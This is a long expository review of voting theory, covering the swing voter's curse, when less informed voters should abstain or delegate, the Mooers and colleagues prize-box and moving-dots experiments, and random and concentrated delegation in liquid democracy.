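In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Those who skipped the amendment were already at the polls, and it was at the top of the ballot, so neither the effort of voting nor fatigue explains why they left it blank. In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), Feddersen and Pesendorfer proposed that less informed people leave such questions to the better informed, even when voting takes no effort.

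Their argument borrows from auction theory. Suppose several companies bid for an oil lease, each with its own estimate of the lease's value. If each bids its estimate, the company with the highest estimate wins and has probably overpaid. A careful bidder therefore asks what must be true about the lease if its bid wins. Similarly, a voter should ask what must be true about the alternatives if her vote decides the election.

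In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it turns out to be cheap. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed think there is a 90% chance that the status quo is better. If they all vote for it, one of their votes can matter only when an informed voter has voted for the alternative, which happens only when the alternative is better. An uninformed voter would therefore do better to vote for the alternative, although she thinks it is probably worse. But if all the uninformed voted for the alternative, the same reasoning would give each of them a reason to vote for the status quo.

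Abstaining avoids this circle. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by creating a tie against that person. An uninformed vote that changes the result is therefore always a vote for the wrong side, which is why the authors call being pivotal a curse.

Their general result, Proposition 1, is that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two candidates strictly prefers abstaining to voting for either. The curse comes entirely from elections in which the other voters are one vote apart, so the result requires some chance that a potential voter is missing. Because they assume an odd number of potential voters, the others could tie but never be one vote apart if everyone were certain to vote. An uninformed voter's ballot would then only replace one coin toss with another, as in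 the odd case of Lemma A.3. *The Swing Voter's Curse: Comment* (Fey and Kim, 2000) corrected an algebraic error in the published proof without changing the result.

The model also includes partisans, who support one candidate whatever the facts. If one candidate has more partisans, some uninformed independents vote for the other to cancel the difference, and the rest abstain. In the paper's example, partisans of the two candidates make up 36 and 28 per cent of the electorate. Independents make up the other 36 per cent, and a tenth of them are informed. About two thirds of the independents, or 24 per cent of the electorate, abstain. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) found that participants adjusted their behaviour in this direction, but by less than the theory predicts.

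A voter with useful information of her own can also suffer from the swing voter's curse. In a group of four, let one voter have accuracy 0.55 and the other three have accuracy 0.6. Her vote matters only when the others split two to one and she sides with the minority, which makes a tie. In those elections she is wrong 55 per cent of the time.

### When nobody knows whether the number of votes is odd or even

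In a real election, a voter rarely knows how many others will vote, so she cannot tell whether her vote could break a tie or create one. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) models this situation with an electorate whose size is random, following a Poisson distribution, and whose members' accuracies vary continuously from one half to one. Every voter has some information but could be wrong, yet in equilibrium a positive share of the electorate always abstains. Each person votes if her accuracy exceeds a threshold that is the same for everyone.

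To find the threshold, compare the elections in which her vote helps with those in which it does harm. A vote for the right alternative matters if the others tie or if the right alternative trails by one. A vote for the wrong alternative matters if the others tie or if the right alternative leads by one. She should vote if

odds(*q*) > [Pr(tie) + Pr(right alternative leads by one)] / [Pr(tie) + Pr(right alternative trails by one)].

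If only ties were possible, the right-hand side would be 1, and everyone more accurate than a coin flip would vote. If only one-vote leads were possible, it would equal the average voter's odds of being right, and nobody less accurate than that average would vote. McMurray shows that in a large electorate it approaches the square root of those odds, so a person should vote if her log-odds of being right are more than half those of the average voter.

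In a country of millions, somebody who is right 80 per cent of the time should still vote, even though an enormous number of her fellow citizens are better informed. Her vote matters only if many of them have made mistakes and the votes are nearly level. However many people vote, a one-vote lead is only as strong as the judgement of one average voter, so McMurray's threshold rises with the size of the electorate but levels off well below 1.

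He works out the limiting threshold for three distributions of accuracy.

| Accuracies in the electorate | Lowest accuracy that votes | Turnout | Winning margin, as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 0.71 | 59% | 70% |
| From 0.5 to 1, most people near 0.5 | 0.64 | 52% | 52% |
| From 0.5 to 0.51, most people near 0.5 | 0.503 | 56% | 1% |

Turnout in all three cases resembles that of real elections, although voting takes no time, effort or money. McMurray considers the last case the most realistic, because large public elections usually end with narrow margins. In the first case the average accuracy is 0.75, so some people who vote are less accurate than average. If everyone has the same accuracy, everyone votes, as in Condorcet's model.

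Even if some voters were infallible, some of the others would still vote. Suppose a fifth of the electorate is never wrong and the accuracies of the rest are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. McMurray puts the threshold for voting at 0.75, so half of the fallible people vote. But his calculation weights the infallible by their share of the whole electorate, when it should use their larger share of those who vote. Correcting this raises the threshold to about 0.79, so about 42 per cent of the fallible people vote and total turnout is 54 per cent instead of 60.

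A person who learns more becomes more willing to vote, but others become more willing to leave the decision to her. Turnout can therefore fall as an electorate becomes better informed.

McMurray also proves that the strategy that maximises decision quality is an equilibrium and that it involves some abstention. In his model, decision quality would fall if voting were compulsory or if people just above the threshold were discouraged from voting. The loss from compulsory voting is tiny in large electorates, where direct voting is almost certain to be right anyway. The equilibrium is optimal only if voting is free, because voting costs make turnout too low. According to McMurray, it makes little difference if people are unsure of their own accuracy or of how accuracy is distributed among the others, but overconfidence raises turnout.

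### Jury theorems with costs and with learning

In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) drop the assumption that voting is free. In their model, each person favours the better alternative with some fixed probability and votes if her cost is no greater than her estimate of the chance that her vote matters. If these estimates are accurate, the chance that any one vote matters shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and eventually only people with no cost vote. Their majority decides the outcome, even if most of the population prefers the other alternative.

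The outcome changes if people believe that their vote has some minimum chance of mattering whenever they expect a tie, however large the electorate. Suppose the better alternative has more supporters overall, but the other has more among those who find voting easy. The worse alternative then leads at low turnout and the better one at high turnout, so they tie at some turnout in between. Equilibria with substantial turnout lie close to that point, because people who find voting burdensome vote only if they expect a near-tie. In some of these equilibria, the probability that the better alternative wins approaches 1 as the population grows. In others, the two alternatives win equally often, so Condorcet's conclusion fails.

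Meir and Ghalme treat the difference between odd and even electorates as negligible in large populations. That is true for the voters they model, who consider only how likely their vote is to matter, but the difference matters to a voter who considers whether her vote would help or harm the decision. If she is more accurate than a coin flip but less accurate than the average voter, she should vote when the others are tied and abstain when they are one vote apart.

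Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, studies voters who have to learn their own accuracy. The voters may be people or, in Karge's intended application, language models. Each answers a series of practice questions, finds out after each one whether she was right, and votes on the final question only if she is confident enough that her accuracy exceeds one half. Karge proves that the group's chance of deciding correctly approaches 1 as the group grows if average accuracy exceeds one half by a fixed amount and voters with accuracy of one half or more always keep some minimum chance of voting.

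In Karge's simulations, half of the voters have accuracy 0.75 and half 0.35, and each practises on 19 questions. Voters start with no opinion about their own accuracy and have a confidence threshold of one half, so they vote only if they got at least ten questions right. About 99 per cent of the better voters and 9 per cent of the worse ones do so. With 50 voters, this rule raises decision quality from about 0.73 to about 0.99. Karge's theorem also guarantees a minimum decision quality for groups of any size, but here that minimum is only 0.17.

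Most of this gain comes from removing voters who are right less than half the time, which helps whether the group is odd or even in size. The gain depends on these voters not knowing how inaccurate they are, since otherwise they could reverse their judgements and vote with accuracy 0.65. When Karge raises the confidence threshold so far that voters with accuracy 0.75 also begin to abstain, decision quality falls.

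Karge prefers abstention to delegation because abstention spreads influence over everyone who still votes, while delegation can concentrate it in a few people. This is an advantage when many people withdraw at once, but if only one voter in an odd electorate withdraws, delegating to somebody more accurate than the rest is better than abstaining.

### The elections in which each choice matters

The table compares one voter's choices when everyone else votes. The voter has accuracy *q*, the delegate has accuracy *p*, and the rest all have accuracy μ, with *p* and μ above one half.

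| Choice | Odd electorate | Even electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining instead of voting | Matters if the others tie, and a coin toss replaces her decision. Helps only if *q* is below one half. | Matters if the others are one vote apart and she opposes the leader, which then wins instead of tying. Helps if *q* is below the probability that such a lead is right, which is μ if *p* = μ. |
| Delegating instead of voting | Matters if the delegate disagrees with her and the rest lean against the delegate by one vote. The result reverses. Helps if odds(*p*) > odds(*q*) × odds(μ). | Matters if the delegate disagrees with her and the rest either tie or lean against the delegate by two votes. A tie becomes a win for the delegate's side, or a defeat becomes a tie. Helps on a weaker condition than in an odd electorate. |
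| Delegating instead of abstaining | Matters if the others tie, and the delegate's decision replaces a coin toss. Helps if *p* is above μ. | Matters if the delegate is on the losing side of a one-vote lead, which becomes a tie. Helps if odds(*p*) > odds(μ)². |

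## When every voter chooses: predictions and experiments

The comparison of voting, abstaining and delegating held everyone else's choice fixed. In a real group, all members choose at about the same time, so a prediction has to cover all their choices together, and equilibria are the natural candidates for such a prediction.

### Why the best plan is an equilibrium

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that sincere voting is not always an equilibrium, even among people who all want the right answer. For example, three voters of accuracy 0.6 choose between A and B, and they know beforehand that A is right with probability 0.65, instead of the even chance assumed so far. If all three vote sincerely, the majority is right with probability 0.648, slightly less than the 0.65 they would get by always picking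 A.

One voter's ballot matters only when the other two disagree, and then their judgements cancel out. Her own judgement has odds of 1.5, which is weaker than the initial odds of 1.86 in favour of A, so she should vote for A even if she judges that B is right. If she does so and the other two keep voting as they judge, decision quality rises to 0.672. No other division of roles does better, and nobody gains by switching alone.

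McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, proved that when voters have common interests, the best arrangement is also stable. If a voter could gain by deviating from it, the change would benefit everyone, so the arrangement would not have been the best. Any jury theorem for sincere voters therefore carries over to strategic ones, because if a group does well by voting sincerely, it has an equilibrium that does at least as well.

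In the example, one voter ignores her judgement and the other two follow theirs, so the three must agree on who does what. People who can't coordinate need a plan that gives identical voters the same instructions. McLennan showed that in a symmetric setting the best plan of this kind is also an equilibrium.

The reason is clear in the model of Mooers and colleagues, where experts share a known accuracy *p* and each non-expert knows only her own. A plan in this model is a single threshold, the accuracy below which a non-expert delegates. Experts always vote, because an expert who delegates to an equally accurate expert only wastes a judgement. Raising the threshold slightly for all non-experts changes decision quality by the sum of the effects of raising it for each of them separately, and these effects are all the same. At the best threshold, provided it lies strictly inside the range of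 accuracies, the sum is zero, so each effect is zero. A non-expert exactly at the threshold then does equally well by voting or delegating. Voting becomes more valuable as her accuracy rises, while the value of delegating doesn't depend on it, so non-experts below the threshold prefer to delegate and those above it prefer to vote.

### Some delegation always beats none

The main theorem of Mooers and colleagues shows that delegation can improve on direct voting in any finite group with at least one expert and more than one non-expert, for any continuous distribution of the non-experts' accuracies from one half up to *p*. Decision quality changes continuously with the threshold, so some threshold is best, and the plan that uses it is an equilibrium. A threshold of one half, at which everyone votes, is not an equilibrium, so it cannot be the best.

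The best threshold is therefore above one half, some people delegate, and decision quality is strictly higher than under direct voting. The proof doesn't give the threshold's value or the size of the improvement. It also requires some non-experts to be barely better than chance, though they can be arbitrarily rare.

The condition that there is more than one non-expert is necessary. Suppose a group has two experts and one non-expert. The non-expert's vote matters only when the experts disagree, and a randomly chosen expert is then right half the time. The non-expert is right at least half the time, so delegating never beats voting.

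Abstention has no such guarantee in groups with an odd number of members. But when both delegation and abstention improve on direct voting, abstention can do better. With one expert of accuracy 0.7 and eight non-experts whose accuracies are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7, direct voting has a decision quality of 0.757, compared with 0.768 for the best equilibrium with delegation and 0.770 for the best equilibrium with abstention.

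### Predictions for five and fifteen voters

For their experiments, Mooers and colleagues chose one group size that slightly favours delegation and one that slightly favours abstention. In both, a fifth of the members are experts with accuracy 0.7, and the others' accuracies are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Group | Rule | Non-experts opt out below | Share who opt out | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
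| 5 voters, 1 expert | Direct voting | – | – | 0.717 |
| | Delegation | 0.543 | 22% | 0.731 |
| | Abstention | 0.580 | 40% | 0.724 |
| 15 voters, 3 experts | Direct voting | – | – | 0.832 |
| | Delegation | 0.532 | 16% | 0.843 |
| | Abstention | 0.581 | 40% | 0.849 |

In the group of five, a voter who is the only one to delegate should do so if her accuracy is below 0.609. The equilibrium threshold is much lower, at 0.543, because of the weighted condition for a delegate who already holds votes. Those who still vote have an average accuracy of about 0.62. A non-expert considering delegation faces one of three situations, depending on the other three non-experts.

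- With probability 0.48, none of them delegates. The expert has one vote, and she should add hers if her accuracy is below 0.587.
- With probability 0.40, exactly one delegates. The expert already has two votes, and a third matters only if both remaining voters oppose the expert. Together they are more reliable than the expert, so she should keep her vote even if she is guessing.
- With probability 0.12, two or three delegate. The expert has a majority, and her choice changes nothing.

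She can't tell which situation she is in. Weighting the first two by how often her choice matters in each gives a break-even accuracy of 0.543.

In the examples that Mooers and colleagues calculated, mostly for groups of up to 45, neither rule raises the chance of a correct decision by more than about 3 per cent. Bigger gains require experts who are far more accurate than everyone else. With one expert of accuracy 0.9 and four people whose accuracies average 0.6 and never exceed 0.7, both rules improve on direct voting by 14 per cent, because the expert should then decide almost alone.

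In the examples where delegation and abstention both have an intermediate threshold, the threshold is higher for abstention. Mooers and colleagues conjecture that this is because delegation concentrates votes in a few hands as well as removing a judgement. Mistakes also do more harm under delegation. In the group of fifteen, the range of thresholds that improve on direct voting is half as wide for delegation as for abstention, and the largest possible loss from delegation is more than six times the largest possible gain. If all twelve non-experts delegate, decision quality falls from 0.832 to 0.767.

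### Equilibria that do worse

The best equilibrium is rarely the only one. In the group of five, if all four non-experts delegate to the expert, decision quality is 0.700, compared with 0.717 under direct voting. A non-expert who took back her vote would face an expert with four votes, so her ballot wouldn't be pivotal. No one gains by deviating alone, so full delegation is an equilibrium, but a weak one, since nobody would lose by deviating either.

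With fifteen voters and three experts, it disappears. Suppose all the other non-experts delegate and each delegated vote goes to one of the three experts at random. The last non-expert's vote matters if one expert holds seven votes and disagrees with the other two, who together hold seven. The pair is right with probability 0.7, but a delegated vote goes to one of them only two times out of three. Delegating then leads to the right decision with probability 0.567, so any non-expert more accurate than that should vote.

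When voters can abstain, it is an equilibrium at both group sizes for all non-experts to do so, for much the same reason as with one expert and two non-experts. In this equilibrium, decision quality is 0.700 with five voters and 0.784 with fifteen.

Dhillon and colleagues examined the equilibria of a related model, in which voters may vote, abstain or delegate to anybody. Voters can still use every plan they had without delegation, so the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best without. They proved this both for voters who know one another's accuracies and for voters who don't. In one of the worst equilibria, all members delegate to the least accurate member, who then decides alone, and no single member can change this by withdrawing their delegation. In another, which can also occur under direct voting, all members vote for A regardless of their own judgment. Neither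 outcome improves as the committee grows.

Theorists often discard equilibria in which somebody uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. In typical committees, this test doesn't rule out either kind of bad equilibrium.

A practical problem with the good equilibria is that they often require identical people to behave differently. In the committee of nine with an expert of accuracy 0.7 and eight members of accuracy 0.6, exactly one of the eight should delegate, but nothing determines which one. If each delegates independently with probability one eighth, exactly one does so 39 per cent of the time, nobody does 34 per cent of the time, and two or more do 26 per cent of the time.

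Some of the best equilibria are more complicated. A member may, for example, delegate if her own judgement favours A and vote otherwise. Because her decision to delegate depends on her judgement, some of her information still affects the result. Dhillon and colleagues give an example in which every best equilibrium treats the two alternatives differently, and the group is right more often when one of them is correct than when the other is. Members would need considerable coordination to arrive at such a plan.

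### When a very well-informed voter solves the coordination problem

Coordination becomes easy if one member is never wrong. She should vote according to her own judgment, whatever the others do. The others can foresee this, so they know that delegating to her adds a vote for the right alternative, which can never hurt and sometimes helps. These two steps of reasoning are enough, and nobody has to guess how the other less informed members will behave. In the terms Dhillon and colleagues use, the game can be solved by repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies, and the solution is the efficient outcome.

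Without delegation, the same reasoning does not determine whether a member should vote or abstain. In a committee of one infallible member and four who are guessing, the infallible member decides and is always right if the other four abstain. But suppose one guesser expects two of the others to vote for A regardless and the third to abstain. If she also abstains, the infallible member loses two to one when B is right, so she should vote for B to force a tie. If she expects the two to vote for B, she should vote for A. Abstaining is best in some cases and bad in others, depending on what her colleagues do, so she has to predict their votes before she can choose.

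The well-informed member can be imperfect, as long as her log-odds exceed the sum of all the other members' log-odds, so that she should overrule them even when they all disagree with her. The accuracy this requires rises as the group grows. Among four others of accuracy 0.6 she needs an accuracy above 0.835, and among fourteen she needs more than 0.996. When the condition holds, the group does best by letting her decide. When delegation should be used sparingly, as with an expert of accuracy 0.7, voters get no such help and have to find the right amount of delegation some other way.

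### The prize-box experiment

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people find it. Their first experiment had 300 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom in sessions of fifteen. A prize was equally likely to be in a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message naming one colour and was told the probability that it was correct, which was 70 per cent for experts and a random number from 50 to 70 per cent for the others. Experts had to vote. The others could vote or, depending on the session, delegate to an expert or abstain.

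After each round, participants learned where the prize was, how many votes each box had received, and usually how many people had delegated or abstained. The computer then reshuffled the groups and drew new experts. Each person played 40 rounds.

The experiment had two versions with 150 participants each. In the first, participants played 20 rounds of each of two treatments. The researchers did not ask those who delegated or abstained how they would have voted, and simulated the missing votes instead. In the second, the computer decided at random after each round whether everybody had to vote. Participants who delegated or abstained therefore also had to name a box, which gave a complete record of what direct voting would have produced.

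Participants understood that weaker information is a reason to opt out, and they delegated and abstained less often as their accuracy rose. About half never voted at one accuracy while opting out at a higher one. In the last ten rounds of each treatment, at least 80 per cent were consistent in this way.

Participants abstained at the right rate, but they delegated between two and three and a half times as often as in the equilibrium that outperforms direct voting. Practice did not change this, since the last ten rounds show the same pattern. At every level of accuracy and in both group sizes, participants delegated more often than they abstained, although the theory predicts the reverse.

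Participants had not settled into the other equilibrium either, in which all the non-experts delegate. Only 7 of 90 participants in the groups of five always delegated, and no such equilibrium exists in the groups of fifteen. Participants also weren't responding sensibly to other people's behaviour, because the best response when others delegate too much is to delegate less.

### Looking only at the decisions that differ

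The frequency of correct decisions followed the same pattern, but only weakly. Groups decided correctly more often with direct voting than with delegation in three of the four comparisons (two group sizes in each of two versions), and at least as often with abstention as with direct voting in all four. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This was to be expected, because the experiment was too small to reliably detect the predicted gain. Each version produced 240 decisions per rule in groups of five and 120 in groups of fifteen. With 240 decisions and a success rate of around 0.72, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.03, twice the predicted gain of 0.014. Delegation and direct voting also led to the same decision more than 70 per cent of the time, and abstention and direct voting more than 84 per cent of the time, which left too few decisions that could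 show which rule was better.

Mooers and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result could vary by resampling the data. They simulated the whole experiment 100,000 times. In each simulation, they drew participants at random with replacement, keeping each person's complete record of choices, then formed groups with the right number of experts and worked out the decision under each rule. To compare two rules, they kept only the decisions on which the rules disagreed and counted which rule was right more often.

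Direct voting came out ahead of delegation in 70 per cent of the simulated experiments with groups of five and in 67 per cent of those with groups of fifteen. It came out ahead of abstention in only 44 and 31 per cent, respectively. In their introduction, Mooers and colleagues describe the first result as direct voting being right in more than two thirds of its disagreements with delegation, but two thirds is the share of simulated experiments in which direct voting came out ahead. Within a typical simulated experiment with groups of five, it was right in about 54 per cent of the disagreements.

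As with a single transfer, a rule's effect on decision quality equals how often it changes the decision, multiplied by its advantage when it does. The table averages the two versions of the experiment and uses the most frequent value in the simulations as the advantage.

| Rule | Decisions that differ from direct voting | Right minus wrong in those decisions | Implied change in decision quality | Predicted change |
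|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, 5 voters | 26% | −0.08 | −0.020 | +0.014 |
| Abstention, 5 voters | 16% | +0.05 | +0.008 | +0.007 |
| Delegation, 15 voters | 22% | −0.05 | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Abstention, 15 voters | 15% | +0.14 | +0.020 | +0.017 |

In groups of five, delegation lowered the share of correct decisions by about two percentage points, or five decisions out of 240. Mooers and colleagues illustrate this result with 110 correct decisions under delegation and 130 without it, but they apply percentages from the decisions where the two rules disagreed, only about 60, to all 240.

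Simulating an experiment 100,000 times adds no information beyond what 300 people did. If delegation did no harm, it would still do worse than direct voting in half the simulated experiments on average, and a figure of 67 or 70 per cent could easily arise by chance. Results also differed a good deal between the two versions. With groups of five, direct voting did better in 85 per cent of the simulated experiments in the first version and 55 per cent in the second. The experiment gives strong evidence that people delegate too much, but weak evidence that this made their decisions worse than direct voting would have.

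### The moving-dots experiment

The laboratory task might have caused the over-delegation by showing participants their own accuracy and the expert's as numbers. Real voters have only a vague sense of how good their judgement is, and some may do worse than a coin flip, a possibility the first experiment did not allow. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using a task from vision research in which nobody knows how accurate anyone is.

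Participants saw 300 moving dots for one second and had to say whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. The rest moved at random. The task was hard because only 5 per cent of the dots moved together for participants in groups of 5 and 15, and 3 per cent for those in groups of 125. The 550 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Half could delegate and half could abstain.

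After a long practice phase, each person judged 120 displays and decided after every judgement whether to vote. The experts were the fifth of each group with the best results over the previous 40 displays. They had to vote, and delegated votes went to one of them at random. Everyone earned money for their own correct answers and for the group's. They saw their own success rate at the end of each phase, but never the group's.

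In the easier version, participants were right 59 per cent of the time on average. Those classed as experts were right 63 per cent of the time and the others 58 per cent. In the harder version, experts were right 59 per cent of the time and the others 55.5 per cent. Across all 120 displays, 9 per cent of participants in the easier version and 12 per cent in the harder one were right less than half the time.

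There was no exact prediction to test because the participants' beliefs about one another were unknown. Participants again delegated more often than they abstained, more than twice as often in groups of five and 60 per cent more often in groups of fifteen. Groups of five decided correctly about 65 per cent of the time, and groups of 125 did so between 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Direct voting was the most accurate rule overall.

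The evidence against delegation is stronger here. The table shows the share of simulated experiments in which direct voting was right more often than the other rule when the two disagreed.

| Group size | Direct voting beats delegation | Direct voting beats abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

The odds condition may explain why delegation did badly. An expert with accuracy 0.63 should have only 1.65 times as many votes as a person with accuracy 0.58. In a group of five in which everybody else votes, a member should delegate only if her accuracy is below about 0.55. Accuracy hardly predicted whether a participant voted, so the typical delegator was about as accurate as the average non-expert. She was too accurate to give up her vote, even to an expert who held no other delegated votes.

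The evidence from groups of 125 is weaker than the figure of 95 per cent suggests, because only one group of that size could delegate. It made 120 decisions, and the simulations reshuffle the choices of those 125 people. Different people might have delegated more or less.

### Why people delegate so much

Mooers and colleagues consider several explanations, including that people feel abstaining is cowardly but handing the decision to an expert is responsible. That would explain a shortage of abstention, but in the first experiment people abstained about as often as they should have and delegated too often.

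The first experiment gives little support to the idea that participants delegated because they distrusted the other non-experts. Someone who thinks too many badly informed people are voting has reason to strengthen the experts by delegating, and not to abstain. But participants could see how many others had delegated in the previous round. If they had worried about others voting too readily, seeing many delegations should have reassured them and led them to keep their own votes. Their choices hardly responded to this information.

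Inflated beliefs about the experts probably contributed in the second experiment. Asked afterwards, participants judged their own accuracy almost perfectly, at 58 per cent on average in the easier version. But they put the experts' accuracy at 71 per cent, when it was 63, and in the harder version at 70 per cent, when it was 59. The experts had been labelled as such after a recent run of good results, which was partly luck. If an expert's accuracy were 0.71 and the others' 0.58, the break-even accuracy would rise from 0.55 to 0.64. A member of a group of five who believed these numbers and thought of herself as average would be right to delegate, but only if nobody else did. If one other member had already delegated, she should keep her vote even if she believed the inflated estimate.

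But beliefs can't be the whole explanation. People with the same beliefs about themselves and the experts still delegated about 25 percentage points more often than they abstained. And in the first experiment, nobody could overestimate the experts, because the screen showed their accuracy.

Mooers and colleagues favour the explanation that voters have trouble seeing the harm in concentrating votes. They distinguish two mistakes. A voter may overlook the loss of her own independent judgement, or she may think only about herself and the expert and forget the other voters. Both mistakes lead her towards the rule that is correct for a group of two, which is to delegate whenever the expert is more accurate. Abstaining makes her think about who will decide instead, and so about the other voters.

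The choices of well-informed participants fit this account. Participants whose messages are right with probability 0.65 or more should not delegate at either group size, but under the two-person rule those below 0.7 should. Among these well-informed participants in the first experiment, 37 per cent delegated and only 9 per cent abstained in groups of five, compared with 27 and 13 per cent in groups of fifteen. Still, most of them kept their votes, and delegation became much rarer as accuracy rose, so most participants were not simply following the two-person rule.

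The two mistakes are hard to tell apart in these data because both produce the same excess. Mooers and colleagues suggest an experiment that could isolate the neglect of lost judgements. One person would distribute votes among computerised experts of known accuracy that always vote as they judge. Since no other people would be making choices that this person could overlook, any excessive concentration of votes must come from misjudging the value of independent opinions.

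### Groups that choose their own delegates

In both experiments by Mooers and colleagues, the organisers picked the experts and each delegated vote was assigned to one of them at random. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2025), Adam Berinsky, Manon Revel and five co-authors studied whether people can find good delegates for themselves. They asked groups of people who knew one another to vote on general-knowledge questions, and each member could choose any other member as a delegate.

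According to Mooers and colleagues' summary, Berinsky and his co-authors examined whether votes move from less to more competent members, and whether a few people are unlikely to end up with too many votes. Their favourable theorem about large groups depends on both conditions, and the results were encouraging on each. But there were few observations, and delegation did not produce a significantly higher share of correct answers than direct voting.

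The two sets of experiments agree on the direction in which votes move. In the prize-box task, too, people delegated more readily the further their own accuracy fell below the expert's, and in the dots task they did so the further they believed it did. The experiments differ in how many votes ended up with the same people. In the dots task the experts were hardly better than those who delegated to them, and in the prize-box task too many people delegated even though they knew exactly how good the experts were. Berinsky and his co-authors did not find the concentration of votes that hurt the laboratory groups, perhaps because people who know each other recognise different friends as knowledgeable and so spread their votes over more delegates. They did not test abstention, so their results cannot show whether a group of acquaintances would have done as well if the members who didn't know the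 answer had not voted.

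## Many delegations at once

In a large electorate, one delegation almost never changes the result, but thousands can. Their effect depends on how unevenly votes are distributed among voters after delegation and on whether the people who receive votes are better judges than the people who delegate them.

### Votes scattered at random

In the simplest case, nobody knows who the good judges are. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2021), in *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences*, divide a population into voters, who all have the same accuracy, and delegators, who don't want to vote. Each delegator's vote goes to a randomly chosen voter. The delegators would abstain if they couldn't delegate, so the group loses no judgements, and any change in decision quality comes from the uneven distribution of votes.

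With one delegator and an odd number of voters, the delegated vote can change the result only if the voters split by a single vote and the delegated vote goes to someone on the losing side, which produces a tie. Three voters of accuracy 0.6 split two to one for the right alternative with probability 0.432 and two to one for the wrong one with probability 0.288. In either case, the delegated vote goes to the outvoted person one time in three, and the coin flip that breaks the tie then reverses the result half the time. Delegation therefore reverses a right decision with probability 0.432/6 = 0.072 and corrects a wrong one with probability 0.288/6 = 0.048, so decision quality falls from 0.648 to 0.624.

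If the number of voters is even, one extra vote makes no difference. It can't overturn a lead of two, and in a tie it is equally likely to go to either side, like the coin toss it replaces.

Gersbach and colleagues prove that randomly delegated votes lower decision quality however many delegators there are. Their proof pairs every split of the voters with its mirror image. For example, delegated votes are as likely to overturn a seven-to-four lead for the right alternative as the same lead for the wrong one. Because the first kind of lead is more common, delegation overturns more right decisions than wrong ones. They state that quality always falls strictly, but this is not quite true, since adding one delegator to exactly four voters has no effect. Quality does fall strictly in their numerical examples, where the number of voters is itself uncertain.

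Gersbach and colleagues illustrate the result with three voters and two delegators. The delegated votes matter only if both go to the same voter, who then has three of the five votes and decides alone. They give the probability of this as 1/9, but that is the probability that both votes go to one particular voter. Any of the three voters could receive both, so the correct probability is 1/3. At accuracy 0.6, decision quality is ⅔ × 0.648 + ⅓ × 0.600 = 0.632, not 0.643 as their formula implies.

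Random delegation could help in Shahkar's model because the votes were badly distributed to begin with. Here everybody starts with one vote, which is already the best distribution for equally accurate voters.

The harm also depends on the alternative with a narrow lead being right more often than wrong, as it is when judgements are independent. Gersbach and colleagues give a counterexample in which the right alternative leads by four supporters to one with probability 0.6, and trails by one supporter to two with probability 0.4. An extra vote can't hurt the right alternative when it leads by three, but when it trails by one, the vote produces a tie one time in three. One random delegation then raises the chance of a right decision from 0.600 to 0.667.

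### Why the harm grows and then fades

In Gersbach and colleagues' main numerical example, the number of voters varies around an average of 20 and each has accuracy 0.6. The table gives decision quality with and without a limit of two votes per voter.

| Delegators | No limit | At most two votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
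| 10 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| 300 | 0.809 | 0.814 |

Delegated votes add noise, because more of them may go to one side by luck. They also reinforce the side with more voters, which receives more of them on average. The noise grows with the square root of the number of delegated votes, while the reinforcement grows in proportion to that number, so the reinforcement outweighs the noise only once enough votes are delegated.

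Suppose 21 voters split 11 to 10. The chance that delegation reverses the result is 0.24 with one delegated vote, 0.31 with five and 0.33 with 20. It then falls to 0.19 with 300 delegated votes and 0.02 with 2,000. A rough calculation shows that, for any lead, the risk is greatest when there are about as many delegators as voters. Gersbach and colleagues prove that the quality of decisions returns to its level without delegation as the number of delegators grows without limit, because every voter then has nearly the same share of the votes.

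They also prove that delegation still does harm if nobody may hold more than a fixed number of votes. Based on numerical examples, they conjecture that this limit never increases the harm. In the table, the limit undoes little of the harm with ten delegators, because some voters still have two votes while others have one. With 300 delegators, every voter reaches the limit, the surplus votes are not counted, and all voters have equal weight again.

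Random delegation is harmless in very large electorates. No matter how many voters delegate, decision quality approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, because no voter is likely to receive a large share of the votes.

### When one good judge collects the votes

People usually try to delegate to somebody better informed, and this can give one person far more votes than random delegation would. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, start with a star-shaped network. The person at the centre has accuracy 4/5, and everybody else has accuracy 2/3 and knows only the person at the centre. Under direct voting, a large group is almost certain to be right. If everybody else delegates to the person at the centre, the group's chance of being right is 4/5, whatever its size.

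The change between these two outcomes is sudden. The next table shows a group of 1,001 people, some of whom delegate to the centre while the rest vote.

| Votes the centre casts | Expected lead for the right alternative among the rest | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 267 | 0.999 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 234 | 0.80 |
| 1,001 | – | 0.80 |

The other voters can correct the centre's mistakes while the expected lead is well above the number of votes at the centre, but not once it is well below. Each delegation near the 250th lowers decision quality by about 0.004, while those before the 200th and after the 300th have hardly any effect. Together, the delegations raise the chance of error from near zero to one in five.

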